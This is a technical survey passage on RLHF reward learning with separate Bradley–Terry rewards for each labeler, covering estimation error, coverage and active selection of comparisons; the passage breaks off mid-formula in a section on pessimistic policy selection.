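# Bradley–Terry preference models with a separate reward for each labeler, and the assumption that those rewards are estimated perfectly

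## Background: learning rewards from the comparisons of several people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Labelers compare two outputs at a time and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model converts their choices into a numerical reward, and further training steers the system towards outputs with high rewards. Usually, a single reward represents all labelers. Because people disagree about what makes a good output, newer theoretical work uses a separate reward for each labeler, and the aim is to train a single system that serves them all. Many proofs in this work assume that the labelers have made enough comparisons, and varied enough ones, for the designer to know every labeler's reward exactly. No real dataset meets this assumption, so it matters which of the theory's conclusions depend on it.

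### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic RLHF process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. ChatGPT was trained in largely the same way. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chat model, and developers use it for preferences that are hard to write down as rules, many of which concern style.

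A context s is the situation the system faces, an action a is what it does there, and a policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context. For a chat model, the context is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The interaction ends after the answer, and theorists call this one-step case a contextual bandit. In a task such as driving, each action changes the next context, and the labeler compares trajectories, which are sequences of contexts and actions. This multi-step case is a Markov decision process.

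To get from choices to rewards, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who in 1929 wanted to measure the playing strengths of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If r(s, a) is the reward of action a in context s, then

P(labeler picks a over b in context s) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

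The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With equal rewards the labeler picks either option half the time. If a is ahead by 1, the labeler picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95%. For trajectories of H steps the rewards along each one simply add up:

P(labeler picks τ over τ′) = σ([r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)] − [r(s′₁, a′₁) + … + r(s′_H, a′_H)]).

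A four-step drive that is better by 0.25 at every step therefore also wins 73% of the time.

These formulas depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Larger differences make the labeler's answers more consistent. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Training a reward model means finding the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE). In the final step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, because a policy optimized only for the estimated reward tends to exploit its errors. Much of the theory omits the penalty and considers the policy with the highest expected reward.

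### Linear rewards over known features

A reward could in principle be any function of context and action. To prove anything about how well one can learn it, theorists mostly take a simple form. They start from a feature map φ, a known function that turns each context and action into a vector of d numbers, and they suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

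The weights θ are the reward parameter. Learning a person's reward now means learning d numbers.

Suppose each answer is scored from 0 to 1 on two features, detail and caution. Answer a has features (0.8, 0.3) and answer b has (0.5, 0.7). A labeler who likes detail and dislikes caution, with θ = (2, −1), gives a the reward 1.3 and b the reward 0.3. The difference is 1, so this labeler picks a over b 73% of the time.

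In robotics and driving, engineers can write such features by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) studied driving with a reward that was linear in hand-coded features plus one feature that a neural network learned from each user's answers. The extra feature improved predictions of the user's choices, so the hand-coded list had left out something the users cared about. For most users, the missing feature involved speed, heading and avoiding collisions.

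Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set up the linear theory on which the work with several labelers builds. For language models, they obtain the features φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained model, which leaves a network that maps a prompt and an answer to a long vector. The standard reward model that Lambert describes is also a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the final internal vector into a single score, so assuming that the reward is linear in φ is fairly harmless. It is a stronger assumption that φ is known. Zhu and colleagues note that in InstructGPT the layers underneath could keep changing while the reward model trained, and that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis.

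### One reward for everybody, or one for each labeler

Zhu and colleagues fit a single θ to all the data. When the comparisons come from many people, this is a pooled fit, which ignores who made each comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare it to inventing one user whose preferences are the average of the population's. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the first answer leaves 49% of its users unhappy every time, while one that mixes the two in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. The pooled rewards of the two answers differ by ln(51/49), about 0.04, and they could differ by the same amount if every person were very nearly indifferent.

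Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this confusion arises with any method fitted to anonymous data. Suppose the answers to a question split evenly. Everyone may be picking at random, half the labelers may firmly favour each option, or nobody may have a preference and the interface forced them to choose. The anonymous record looks the same in all three cases, so no test can tell them apart, however many answers are collected. Asking the same person twice helps. Two answers from different people conflict half the time whether people pick at random or form two firm camps, but two answers from the same person conflict half the time if people pick at random and never if their preferences are firm. The paper shows that the gap between the conflict rate across people and the rate within one person exactly measures the lasting part of the disagreement.

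How much of the disagreement between labelers is lasting is an empirical question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labeled preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. This counts against treating disagreement as simple noise, but it is weaker evidence that each person has a fixed reward. A labeler who likes short answers will probably like them again tomorrow, but two labelers who interpreted a vague prompt differently might well not differ in the same way on the next one.

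The alternative to pooling is to keep the labeler's identity with every answer and fit a separate parameter θ_i for labeler i:

P(labeler i picks a over b in context s) = σ(⟨θ_i, φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)⟩).

All k labelers share the same feature map and differ only in their weights. Suppose the labeler with weights (2, −1) has a colleague with weights (1, 2), who also likes detail but likes caution more. Answer a is worth 1.4 to the colleague and answer b is worth 1.9, so the colleague picks a only about 38% of the time. Neither of them is making a mistake. As Barreto and colleagues remark, the extra data requirement is small, because a label that distinguishes raters without identifying them is enough, and whoever collects the answers already has that information.

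Barreto and colleagues want to use the separate rewards to personalise, by finding out who the user is and answering accordingly. With perfect knowledge of the user, this can never do worse on average than giving everyone the same answer. But some decisions, such as how a public chatbot behaves by default, have to be the same for everyone, so somebody has to combine the rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) object in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that the pooled fit makes this choice without anyone noticing, because the fitting procedure settles how conflicting preferences trade off. In their example, half the population gives options A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair comes out at 50–50, so an arbitrary tie-break may pick A or C, which gives half the people a reward of 0. The separate rewards show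 that B would give everyone ½.

### Social welfare

Combining the rewards takes a rule, and the commonest is to average. Labeler i's expected reward under policy π is

J_i(π) = E[⟨θ_i, φ(s, π(s))⟩],

where E stands for the average over the contexts that the system meets. (For trajectories, the rewards of the steps add up inside the average.) The social welfare of π is the mean over labelers, W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + J_k(π)) / k. In the example with two labelers, answer a has an average reward of 1.35 and answer b of 1.1, so welfare favours a.

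In the example of Zhong and colleagues, options A, B and C each have an average reward of exactly ½, so averaging does not favor B. Singling out B requires a rule that is sensitive to how rewards are distributed among people. Zhong and colleagues study two such rules: the egalitarian rule, which uses only the worst-off party's value, and the Nash rule, which takes the geometric mean of the parties' values. Their example therefore gives no reason to prefer separate rewards over a pooled fit if one wants only the average.

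In other examples, the option with higher welfare ranks lower in a pooled fit. Suppose three labelers compare options a and b on one question. Option a is ahead by 4 for the first labeler and behind by 1.5 for each of the other two. The average difference is +⅓, so option a has higher welfare. But the first labeler picks option a 98% of the time and the others pick it 18% of the time each, which makes 45% overall, so a pooled fit to that question puts option b ahead. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a very strong preference moves the pooled share barely further than a fairly strong one.

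In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent answers imply a stronger preference, and a labeler with weights twice as large counts twice as much in the welfare W. Whether they should is debatable, because a person may answer consistently without caring very much. The theory usually sets an upper limit on the length of θ_i, which caps how much any one labeler can count but doesn't resolve this question.

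### The assumption of perfect estimates

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies this setting, with k labelers who have linear Bradley–Terry rewards and one policy for all of them. It focuses on labelers who answer falsely to pull the policy their own way, and shows by small examples that existing methods give them a reason to do so. Before the examples, it assumes "without loss of generality" that n, the number of comparisons from each labeler, "is sufficiently large with appropriate policy coverage" for the algorithms to obtain "perfect estimates". In other proofs, it assumes infinitely many comparisons with full coverage, or direct access to the parameters. In each case the algorithm has θ₁, …, θ_k without error, so the only thing left to study is how it uses them. A perfect estimate here recovers the parameter behind the answers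 a labeler gave, which for a dishonest labeler is not the true one.

Estimating every labeler's reward perfectly requires three conditions. First, the model must be correct, meaning that every labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear reward over the known features. Second, there must be many choices to learn from, because each one is partly random. Third, the comparisons must be varied, a requirement called "coverage". If the two answers in every pair were equally cautious, the caution feature would cancel out of every comparison, and the designer could not learn how much the labeler values caution, however many choices were collected.

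If a reward estimate is inaccurate only because there are too few answers, the error shrinks as more come in. If the comparisons never test a feature, more answers of the same kind don't show how the labeler values it. If the model is wrong, more data can make the designer increasingly certain of a parameter that does not describe the labeler.

The assumption of perfect estimates is more of a concern in some proofs than in others. It is reasonable in a proof that a method gives labelers a reason to answer falsely, because it rules out bad data as the cause of the failure. In a guarantee that a method works well, however, the assumption helps the method, and anyone relying on the guarantee needs the right model, enough answers and enough variety in them. For each result, it therefore matters which of these three conditions the proof uses, and how much of the conclusion remains when that condition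 holds only roughly.

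## Estimating one labeler's reward parameters

If a labeler could compare the same two answers any number of times, the designer would learn p, the exact probability that the labeler picks a over b. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the rewards then gives

⟨θ_i, φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)⟩ = log(p / (1 − p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Real labelers seldom see a pair twice, so the designer has to combine their answers to many different pairs. Unlimited repetition is still a good place to begin, because it shows what even perfect data cannot settle.

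### What unlimited comparisons identify

Each pair gives one linear equation in the d weights, with coefficients given by the feature difference x = φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). In the earlier example with detail and caution, answers a and b differ by x = (0.3, −0.4), so a share of 73% gives 0.3θ₁ − 0.4θ₂ = 1. The weights (2, −1) and (0, −2.5) both satisfy this equation. A second pair with x = (0.5, 0.5) and a share of 62% adds 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ = 0.5, and only (2, −1) satisfies both equations. In general, d pairs are enough if their feature differences are linearly independent.

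Any feature with the same value for both options drops out of x, including features that describe only the prompt. Comparisons therefore don't determine the level of reward, so theorists set it by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, and Fang and colleagues mention setting the value of one chosen option to zero instead.

The missing level doesn't matter when welfare is an average. Adding 10 to one labeler's rewards raises the welfare of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But the egalitarian and Nash rules depend on each labeler's absolute level of welfare, so anyone who uses them must set a zero point for each labeler by some other means. The harm from an untested direction depends on which policies the designer wants to compare.

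The length of θ_i is harder to estimate than its direction. Doubling every weight doesn't change which option the labeler prefers in any pair, only how reliably they choose it. For example, a reward difference of 1 becomes 2, which raises the probability that they choose the preferred option from 73% to 88%. The designer can therefore estimate the length only from how inconsistent the labeler's choices are.

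This reading assumes that all labelers are equally noisy. Zhu and colleagues note that all rewards can be divided by a "temperature" parameter, which they set to 1. A labeler with rewards R and temperature T gives each answer with the same probability as one with rewards R/T and temperature 1, so the designer can learn only the ratio from comparisons. Setting every temperature to 1 makes the unit of reward the gap at which a labeler picks the better option 73% of the time. Suppose two labelers care equally about the outcome, but one answers carelessly and has twice the temperature. The careless labeler's estimated weight vector will be half as long, and the designer could not tell from any number of comparisons that carelessness was the cause.

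With only one labeler, the length of θ would not matter, because θ and 10θ have the same best policy. With several labelers, the length of each θ_i determines how much that labeler counts in the average. Length is hardest to estimate for a labeler who always answers consistently. From enough varied pairs, the designer can learn the direction of such a labeler's θ_i, for example that the labeler likes detail twice as much as they dislike caution, but the answers put no upper limit on its length. No finite θ_i produces perfectly consistent answers forever, but a long one can easily do so for as long as anybody collects data.

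Suppose one labeler prefers option a by 6 and another prefers option b by 9. Average welfare favours b by 1.5, a large gap. In the model, the first labeler goes against their own preference about once in 400 comparisons and the second about once in 8,100. If each compares a and b 200 times, there is a 59% chance that neither ever does so. The data then contain 200 choices of a from one labeler and 200 choices of b from the other, which gives no reason to favour b.

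Response times can also be evidence of how strong a preference is, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of this kind. Because some people are generally faster than others, the method compares times only within a group, such as the answers of one annotator, and uses only their order. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The method is useful for learning which of a labeler's preferences are strong, but it doesn't help with adding rewards across labelers, because it deliberately discards comparisons between different people's times.

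### The maximum-likelihood estimate and its error

With a limited number of comparisons, the designer turns to the MLE. Let x_j be the feature difference in comparison j, and let y_j be 1 if labeler i picked the first option and −1 if they picked the second. The logarithm of the probability of all n answers is

ℓ_i(θ) = log σ(y₁⟨θ, x₁⟩) + … + log σ(y_n⟨θ, x_n⟩),

and the MLE, written θ̂_i, is the θ that maximizes it. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no constant term. The function is concave, so a search for the maximum cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

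To measure the error, theorists use the comparison covariance

Σ_i = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ) / n

and the norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). The norm has a simple meaning here. If v is the error θ̂_i − θ_i, then ‖v‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the pairs that the labeler saw. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when Σ_i is invertible, the error satisfies

‖θ̂_i − θ_i‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), with γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)),

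with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a universal constant, L is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and B is an upper limit on the length of θ_i. All parameters that lie within this distance of θ̂_i form an ellipsoid around it, called the confidence ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions where the options differed a lot and wide in directions where they differed little.

The proof compares the slope of the average log-likelihood, ℓ_i/n, with its curvature. At the true parameter, the slope would be zero if the answers matched their probabilities exactly, but because the answers are random, its size is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). At the MLE, the slope is zero or the estimate is on the boundary of the allowed region. If the curvature is at least γ everywhere between the two points, the distance between them is at most the size of the slope at the true parameter divided by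 γ, which gives the bound.

The constant γ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. A comparison with a reward difference of z adds curvature in proportion to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals 1 / (2 + e^(−z) + e^z). This is ¼ when the labeler is equally likely to pick either option and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain. The labeler picks the better option 99.3% of the time if the difference is 5 and 99.8% if it is 6, so the designer learns little about the exact size of the preference from a predictable answer. The bound uses the smallest curvature that any allowed parameter could produce.

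The value of 1/γ is about 5 when LB = 1 and about 150 when LB = 5. The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with 1/γ², so the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons in the second case. These figures are too low if L limits the features themselves, because two vectors of length L can differ by as much as 2L. The proof by Zhu and colleagues accordingly uses 2LB, although the statement of the result uses LB, which is correct when L limits the feature differences. With 2LB, 1/γ is about 9.5 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. Comparing trajectories can make 1/γ larger still, because the feature differences add up over the steps. If LB = 1 for a single step, two 20-step trajectories can differ in reward by 20, for which 1/γ is about 485 million.

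The bound is pessimistic because it treats every comparison as the least informative one possible and includes the full factor 1/γ. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give each comparison its own curvature, and their bound on the loss from the resulting policy has a factor of √(1/γ), about 12 instead of 150. They believe this dependence is unavoidable when performance is measured by rewards rather than choice probabilities. Strong preferences are therefore harder to measure than weak ones, but by less than the simpler bound suggests.

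Kleine Buening and colleagues build one ellipsoid of this kind for each labeler. Each of the k ellipsoids must contain its labeler's true parameter at the same time, so log(k/δ) replaces log(1/δ). This term grows slowly with k. With δ = 0.05, going from one labeler to 1,000 raises it from 3 to about 10. They give the radius only roughly, as √((d + log(k/δ))/n), and leave γ in the constant. For a fixed B, this is a legitimate way to state a rate, and the radius does shrink to zero as n grows. But without the constant, a reader can't tell whether 500 comparisons per labeler give a nearly perfect estimate or a nearly useless one.

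Labelers sometimes rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues show that this gives a valid estimate, but that fitting the whole ranking directly gives one with smaller variance in large samples.

### Twenty comparisons on one feature

An example with one feature shows how far real estimates are from perfect ones. Suppose the two options always differ by 1 on that feature. Then σ(θ) is the probability that the labeler picks the option with more of the feature. If the labeler picks that option in w of n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is log(w / (n − w)).

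With 15 wins in 20, the estimate is log 3, about 1.10. Its standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.75 × 0.25), about 0.52, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. The labeler might be nearly indifferent or might pick the favoured option almost nine times in ten. Even for this single weight, cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 2,100 comparisons.

If the option wins all 20 times, the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so the estimate is infinite. This is the usual outcome for a labeler with a strong preference. With θ = 5, each answer favours the option with probability 99.3%, and all 20 answers do so about 87% of the time. Another 12% of the time there is exactly one exception, which gives an estimate of log 19, or about 2.94. The estimate is therefore either infinite or far too low. The labeler would have to make just over 100 comparisons to have an even chance of producing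 at least one exception.

The usual remedies make the estimate finite by adding information from outside the data. Zhu and colleagues consider only parameters of length at most B, so 20 wins in 20 comparisons give the estimate B, whatever B is. Fang and colleagues describe adding a penalty on large values or a prior distribution for the parameters. A normal prior centred on zero has the same effect on the best estimate as a penalty on θ². The table shows how such a prior changes the estimate in the one-feature case.

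| Wins in 20 | MLE | Standard error | Estimate with prior variance 1 | Estimate with prior variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 1.03 | 1.81 | 2.69 |
| 20 | infinite | – | 2.13 | 3.91 |

The choice of prior makes little difference to the estimate at 15 wins but nearly doubles it at 20. Without a prior, 20 wins give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 1.8 on θ and no upper bound. If the designer then averages rewards over labelers, the influence of the most consistent labelers depends on the prior or on B. A prior centred on zero also shrinks the estimated weights of people who have answered few questions, so they count for less than equally opinionated people who have answered many.

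Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the length of the true parameter but not the length of the MLE in their algorithm, so the algorithm's first step has no solution when a labeler's record is unanimous. Assuming perfect estimates removes this problem along with the ordinary noise, since a labeler with a finite θ_i will eventually contradict themselves.

### When the estimate exists with many features

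With many features, the estimate is infinite whenever some set of weights agrees with every answer the labeler gave, even if the record isn't unanimous. Multiplying those weights by 10, then by 100, makes every answer more probable each time, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite weights. Adding features makes such weights more likely to exist. For example, a labeler who contradicts themselves about detail may look perfectly consistent once the model also includes caution, length and tone.

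Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 condition for the special case in which each option has its own reward. The MLE exists and is unique exactly when some option in each group has beaten one in the other, however the options are divided into two groups. The condition fails if one option wins every time, or if a group of options never loses to the rest.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, work out how much data logistic regression needs for the estimate to exist when the features are normally distributed. As d and n grow with the ratio d/n fixed, the probability that the estimate exists tends to 1 if d/n is below a certain threshold and to 0 if it is above. In their simulations with 4,000 observations, the change occurred very close to the predicted threshold. The threshold is the same for a model without a constant term,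 which is the form used for comparisons.

For a labeler who picks at random, the threshold is ½, so with fewer than two comparisons per feature, some reward almost always fits the random choices perfectly. As preferences become stronger, the threshold falls towards zero, because a more consistent labeler makes fewer contradictory choices. If the labeler's reward differences have a standard deviation of 3, the formula of Candès and Sur puts the threshold at about 0.27, or nearly four comparisons per feature. A feature vector from a language model might have 2,000 entries, in which case each labeler would have to make more than 7,000 comparisons before an estimate was even likely to exist, let alone be accurate. Real features are not normally distributed, so the exact figure will differ, but n should still have to be several times d for other features that vary freely. Estimating the reward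 of a labeler who makes fewer comparisons than this requires a prior or data from other labelers.

### Predicting choices and recovering parameters

A reward estimate can be good because it correctly predicts which option the labeler prefers in a new pair, or because it is close to the labeler's actual weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study both goals in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. In their setting, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale, so only the trade-offs between features have to be learned. They first suppose that the pairs come from an unknown distribution that the learner can't control, and they call an estimate efficient if the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision.

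If the labeler never errs, the learner finds out from each answer which side of a boundary the weights are on. For any distribution of pairs, it needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons to predict all but a fraction ε of new answers correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same data may not be enough to recover the weights. For example, if one option in every pair is better on all features, any labeler with non-negative weights will pick it, so a learner can predict every answer without learning anything about the weights.

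Bradley–Terry noise reverses the second result. Take two labelers with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two pairs with feature differences (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Without noise, both labelers always pick the first option, so their answers are identical. With noise, the first labeler picks it 92% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second, while the second labeler picks it 88% and 92% of the time. Ge and colleagues say that a structured noise model makes each answer more informative. They extend the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to some other noise models, and they point out that it bounds the error in the weights themselves, measured in ordinary distance, whenever the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_i stays above some positive number.

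Telling 92% from 88% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 answers to each pair. The method also depends entirely on the logistic curve being correct, because the labeler's favourite option is the same in both pairs and only the frequency of mistakes distinguishes the weights. If the curve has a slightly different shape, the method still returns weights that are precise but wrong.

Noise has the opposite effect on prediction. Ge and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry noise, no method can efficiently predict the truly preferred option for every possible distribution of pairs. Their proof uses a distribution that always presents a pair of almost equally good options. The labeler's answers are then split nearly 50–50, so identifying the better option takes an enormous number of them. These errors matter little when choosing a policy, because a mistake about a near-tie barely reduces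 reward. Prediction becomes efficient again if the features are spread out enough that near-ties are rare.

To find the best policy for one labeler, it is enough to know which option that labeler prefers in every context, because the best policy picks that option. This is not enough to maximize average welfare over several labelers. In the earlier example with three labelers, someone who predicted all three preferences correctly would know that b wins by two to one, but not that a has the higher welfare. Bounding the error in the estimated weights does bound the error in welfare. If each labeler's estimated reward difference is off by at most 0.1, the average difference is also off by at most 0.1. The theory therefore needs accurate weights, which are harder to obtain than accurate predictions of preferences, and it also needs the scale that Ge and colleagues fix by assumption.

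### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The weights are much easier to recover if the designer can choose the pairs instead of taking them as given. Ge and colleagues describe a method for a labeler without noise. It keeps track of all the weights that are still consistent with the answers, constructs a pair whose feature difference cuts this set roughly in half, and discards the half that the answer rules out. The number of questions is of the order d log(√d/ε), where ε is the remaining error, so each further halving of the error takes only about d more questions. With randomly drawn data and noisy answers, halving the error requires four times as many comparisons in total.

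When the labeler's answers are noisy, the method asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the two options must be nearly equal in value for this labeler, which gives precise information about the trade-off between features. The total number of questions remains polynomial under the Bradley–Terry model. Two obstacles limit the method's use for language models. First, the designer has to produce options with exactly the right features, and nobody knows how to write an answer that matches a given vector of feature values. Second, the method estimates only the trade-offs between features, because it assumes that the weights sum to 1.

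Choosing which pairs to show can also help estimate the length of θ_i. In the one-feature example with θ = 5, options that differ by 1 give almost no information, because the labeler nearly always picks the same one. Options that differ by 0.48 have a reward difference of 2.4, and the labeler picks the better one about 92% of the time. Each answer then gives about 2.6 times as much information about θ, and the chance of 20 identical answers falls from 87% to about 18%. Pairs that are too close don't help either, since an exact tie produces a 50–50 split whatever the length of θ. The best difference depends on θ, so the designer has to adjust the questions as the answers come in. If a labeler is perfectly consistent on even the closest pairs, no choice of questions reveals the length.

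Das and colleagues work with existing prompts and candidate answers, which is closer to how developers collect data. Their first example shows how picking prompts at random can fail. There are N prompts with two answers each, and the first answer is always better. The feature difference is (1, 0) for all prompts but one, and (−½, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. A small random sample will probably miss that prompt, and with preferences as strong as in the example, the labeler will probably choose the first answer in every comparison. The length-limited MLE then puts all its weight on the first feature and picks the wrong answer to the remaining prompt. With N = 1,000 and 50 comparisons, this happens about 90% of the time, and the loss on that prompt is 6.9.

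Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt, so they count this as a failure that more careful sampling should prevent. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.007. The example is a good reason to choose prompts actively if a bad response to a rare prompt could do serious damage, but it gives little reason to do so if the goal is a high average reward, which is what social welfare uses.

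Active Preference Optimization refits the reward after every answer, then selects the prompt and pair for which the current estimate is least certain. For a feature difference x, the uncertainty is √(xᵀH⁻¹x), where H is the sum of the curvature from all comparisons so far and a small constant term. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss on even the worst prompt falls in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues had suggested a similar rule, which chooses the pair whose feature difference the past data cover worst.

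Das and colleagues ran an experiment on film reviews using GPT-2, a small language model, with a sentiment classifier as the labeler. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the comparisons was more accurate on new pairs than one trained on a random 40%. After the full training process, the text produced with active selection beat the text from the random baseline 60% of the time. The result was also 60 to 40 on a dataset of dialogues with a larger model, Gemma 2B, but for that test they had deliberately filled the training data with close pairs, where they expected random selection to do badly. Each experiment had a single source of judgement, so the results are evidence about learning one reward, not about learning k rewards from people who each have limited patience.

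When several labelers may answer falsely, active selection can also let them influence which questions come later. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that labelers in their setting cannot influence how well their own data cover the features, because the pairs are fixed in advance and the labelers supply only the answers. In the theoretical version of Active Preference Optimization, later questions depend on a labeler's early answers because H depends on the current estimate. The practical version that Das and colleagues used in their experiments replaces H with a matrix built from the feature differences alone. Its choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so a designer could draw up each labeler's list in advance.

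## Policy coverage: which comparisons the data must contain

The error bound for the MLE limits the typical error in reward differences for the pairs a labeler saw. But the designer needs to know how much reward a policy would earn, and the policy may depend on features that those pairs hardly tested. Coverage coefficients measure how much larger the error can be for the policy than for the pairs.

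### From errors in the weights to errors in a policy's value

With a linear reward, a policy's value to labeler i depends only on its expected features, z(π) = E[φ(s, π(s))], because J_i(π) = ⟨θ_i, z(π)⟩. In a multi-step task the policy also influences which contexts come up, so Kleine Buening and colleagues average the features over the contexts that the policy visits. The coverage coefficient of π in labeler i's data is the length of this vector, measured in the inverse of the comparison covariance:

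κ_i(π) = √(z(π)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z(π)).

The inverse is large in directions where the two options hardly differed, so a policy has a high coefficient if its features point in directions with little data.

The error in the policy's estimated value is ⟨θ̂_i − θ_i, z(π)⟩. Multiplying one side of the inner product by Σ_i^(1/2) and the other by Σ_i^(−1/2) leaves it unchanged, so

|⟨θ̂_i − θ_i, z(π)⟩| = |⟨Σ_i^(1/2)(θ̂_i − θ_i), Σ_i^(−1/2) z(π)⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂_i − θ_i‖_Σ · κ_i(π).

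The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first factor is the error that the MLE bound controls, and it shrinks like √(d/n). The second depends on the policy and on which pairs the labeler saw.

In the earlier example with two features, detail and caution, suppose every comparison varies only one of them, by 1. If a share p of the comparisons varies detail, Σ_i has p and 1 − p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A policy that is both detailed and cautious, with features (1, 1), then has the coefficient κ = √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the error in its value is κ√(d/n). Here d = 2, so an error of 0.1 takes n = 2κ²/0.01 comparisons. The table gives the figures for this policy and for one that is detailed but not cautious.

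| Pairs varying detail / caution | Coefficient of (1, 1) | Comparisons for error 0.1 | Coefficient of (1, 0) | Comparisons for error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2 | 800 | 1.41 | 400 |
| 90/10 | 3.33 | 2,200 | 1.05 | 220 |
| 99/1 | 10.05 | 20,200 | 1.01 | 200 |
| 100/0 | infinite | no number suffices | 1 | 200 |

At 99/1, only about 200 of the 20,200 comparisons concern caution, and the rest add almost nothing to what the designer knows about (1, 1). The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the numbers themselves. Even when the labeler is close to indifferent, which makes each answer as informative as possible, the standard error of the estimated value is 2κ/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes twice as many comparisons as the table lists.

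In the last row Σ_i has no inverse. The usual remedy, which Kleine Buening and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI. This makes the coefficient finite but does not fix the estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the error bound with λI included, and it adds λB² to the bound on the squared error, where B is the upper limit on the length of θ_i. The coefficient of (1, 1) is now at least 1/√λ and the bound on the parameter error is at least B√λ, up to a constant, so their product is at least B for every λ and every n. The bound therefore adds nothing to what the designer knew about the labeler's weight on caution before collecting any data.

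### One policy or every policy

Single-policy coverage is the coefficient κ_i(π) of one named policy, usually the best one. Uniform coverage is the largest coefficient of any available policy, κ_i = max κ_i(π). If policies can have any features between 0 and 1, uniform coverage at 99/1 is 10.05, while the single-policy coverage of (1, 0) is 1.01. If (1, 0) were the best policy, the data would be excellent for estimating its value but poor for ruling out (1, 1).

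Kleine Buening and colleagues need both kinds of coverage. Their welfare guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy with the highest social welfare, and their guarantee against false reports depends on uniform coverage, since a false report could pull the choice towards any policy. With k labelers, the largest of their k coverage coefficients enters the welfare bound, so each labeler's own comparisons must cover the welfare-maximizing policy, which may be nobody's favourite. A labeler who has only compared variations on their favourite kind of answer may have given the designer little information about that policy.

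### Pessimism and the four-option example

Suppose there is one labeler, and the designer picks the policy π̂ with the highest value under the MLE. The loss from picking π̂ instead of the best policy π* is at most the error in the estimated value of π* plus the error in the estimated value of π̂. The second error is harder to control, since a policy can be picked because its value is greatly overestimated. Such overestimates are most common where data are sparse. Because π̂ could be any policy, this argument requires uniform coverage.

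A pessimistic designer judges each policy by its worst value over the confidence ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid has radius f, this worst value is

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂_i, z(π)⟩ − f · κ_i(π),

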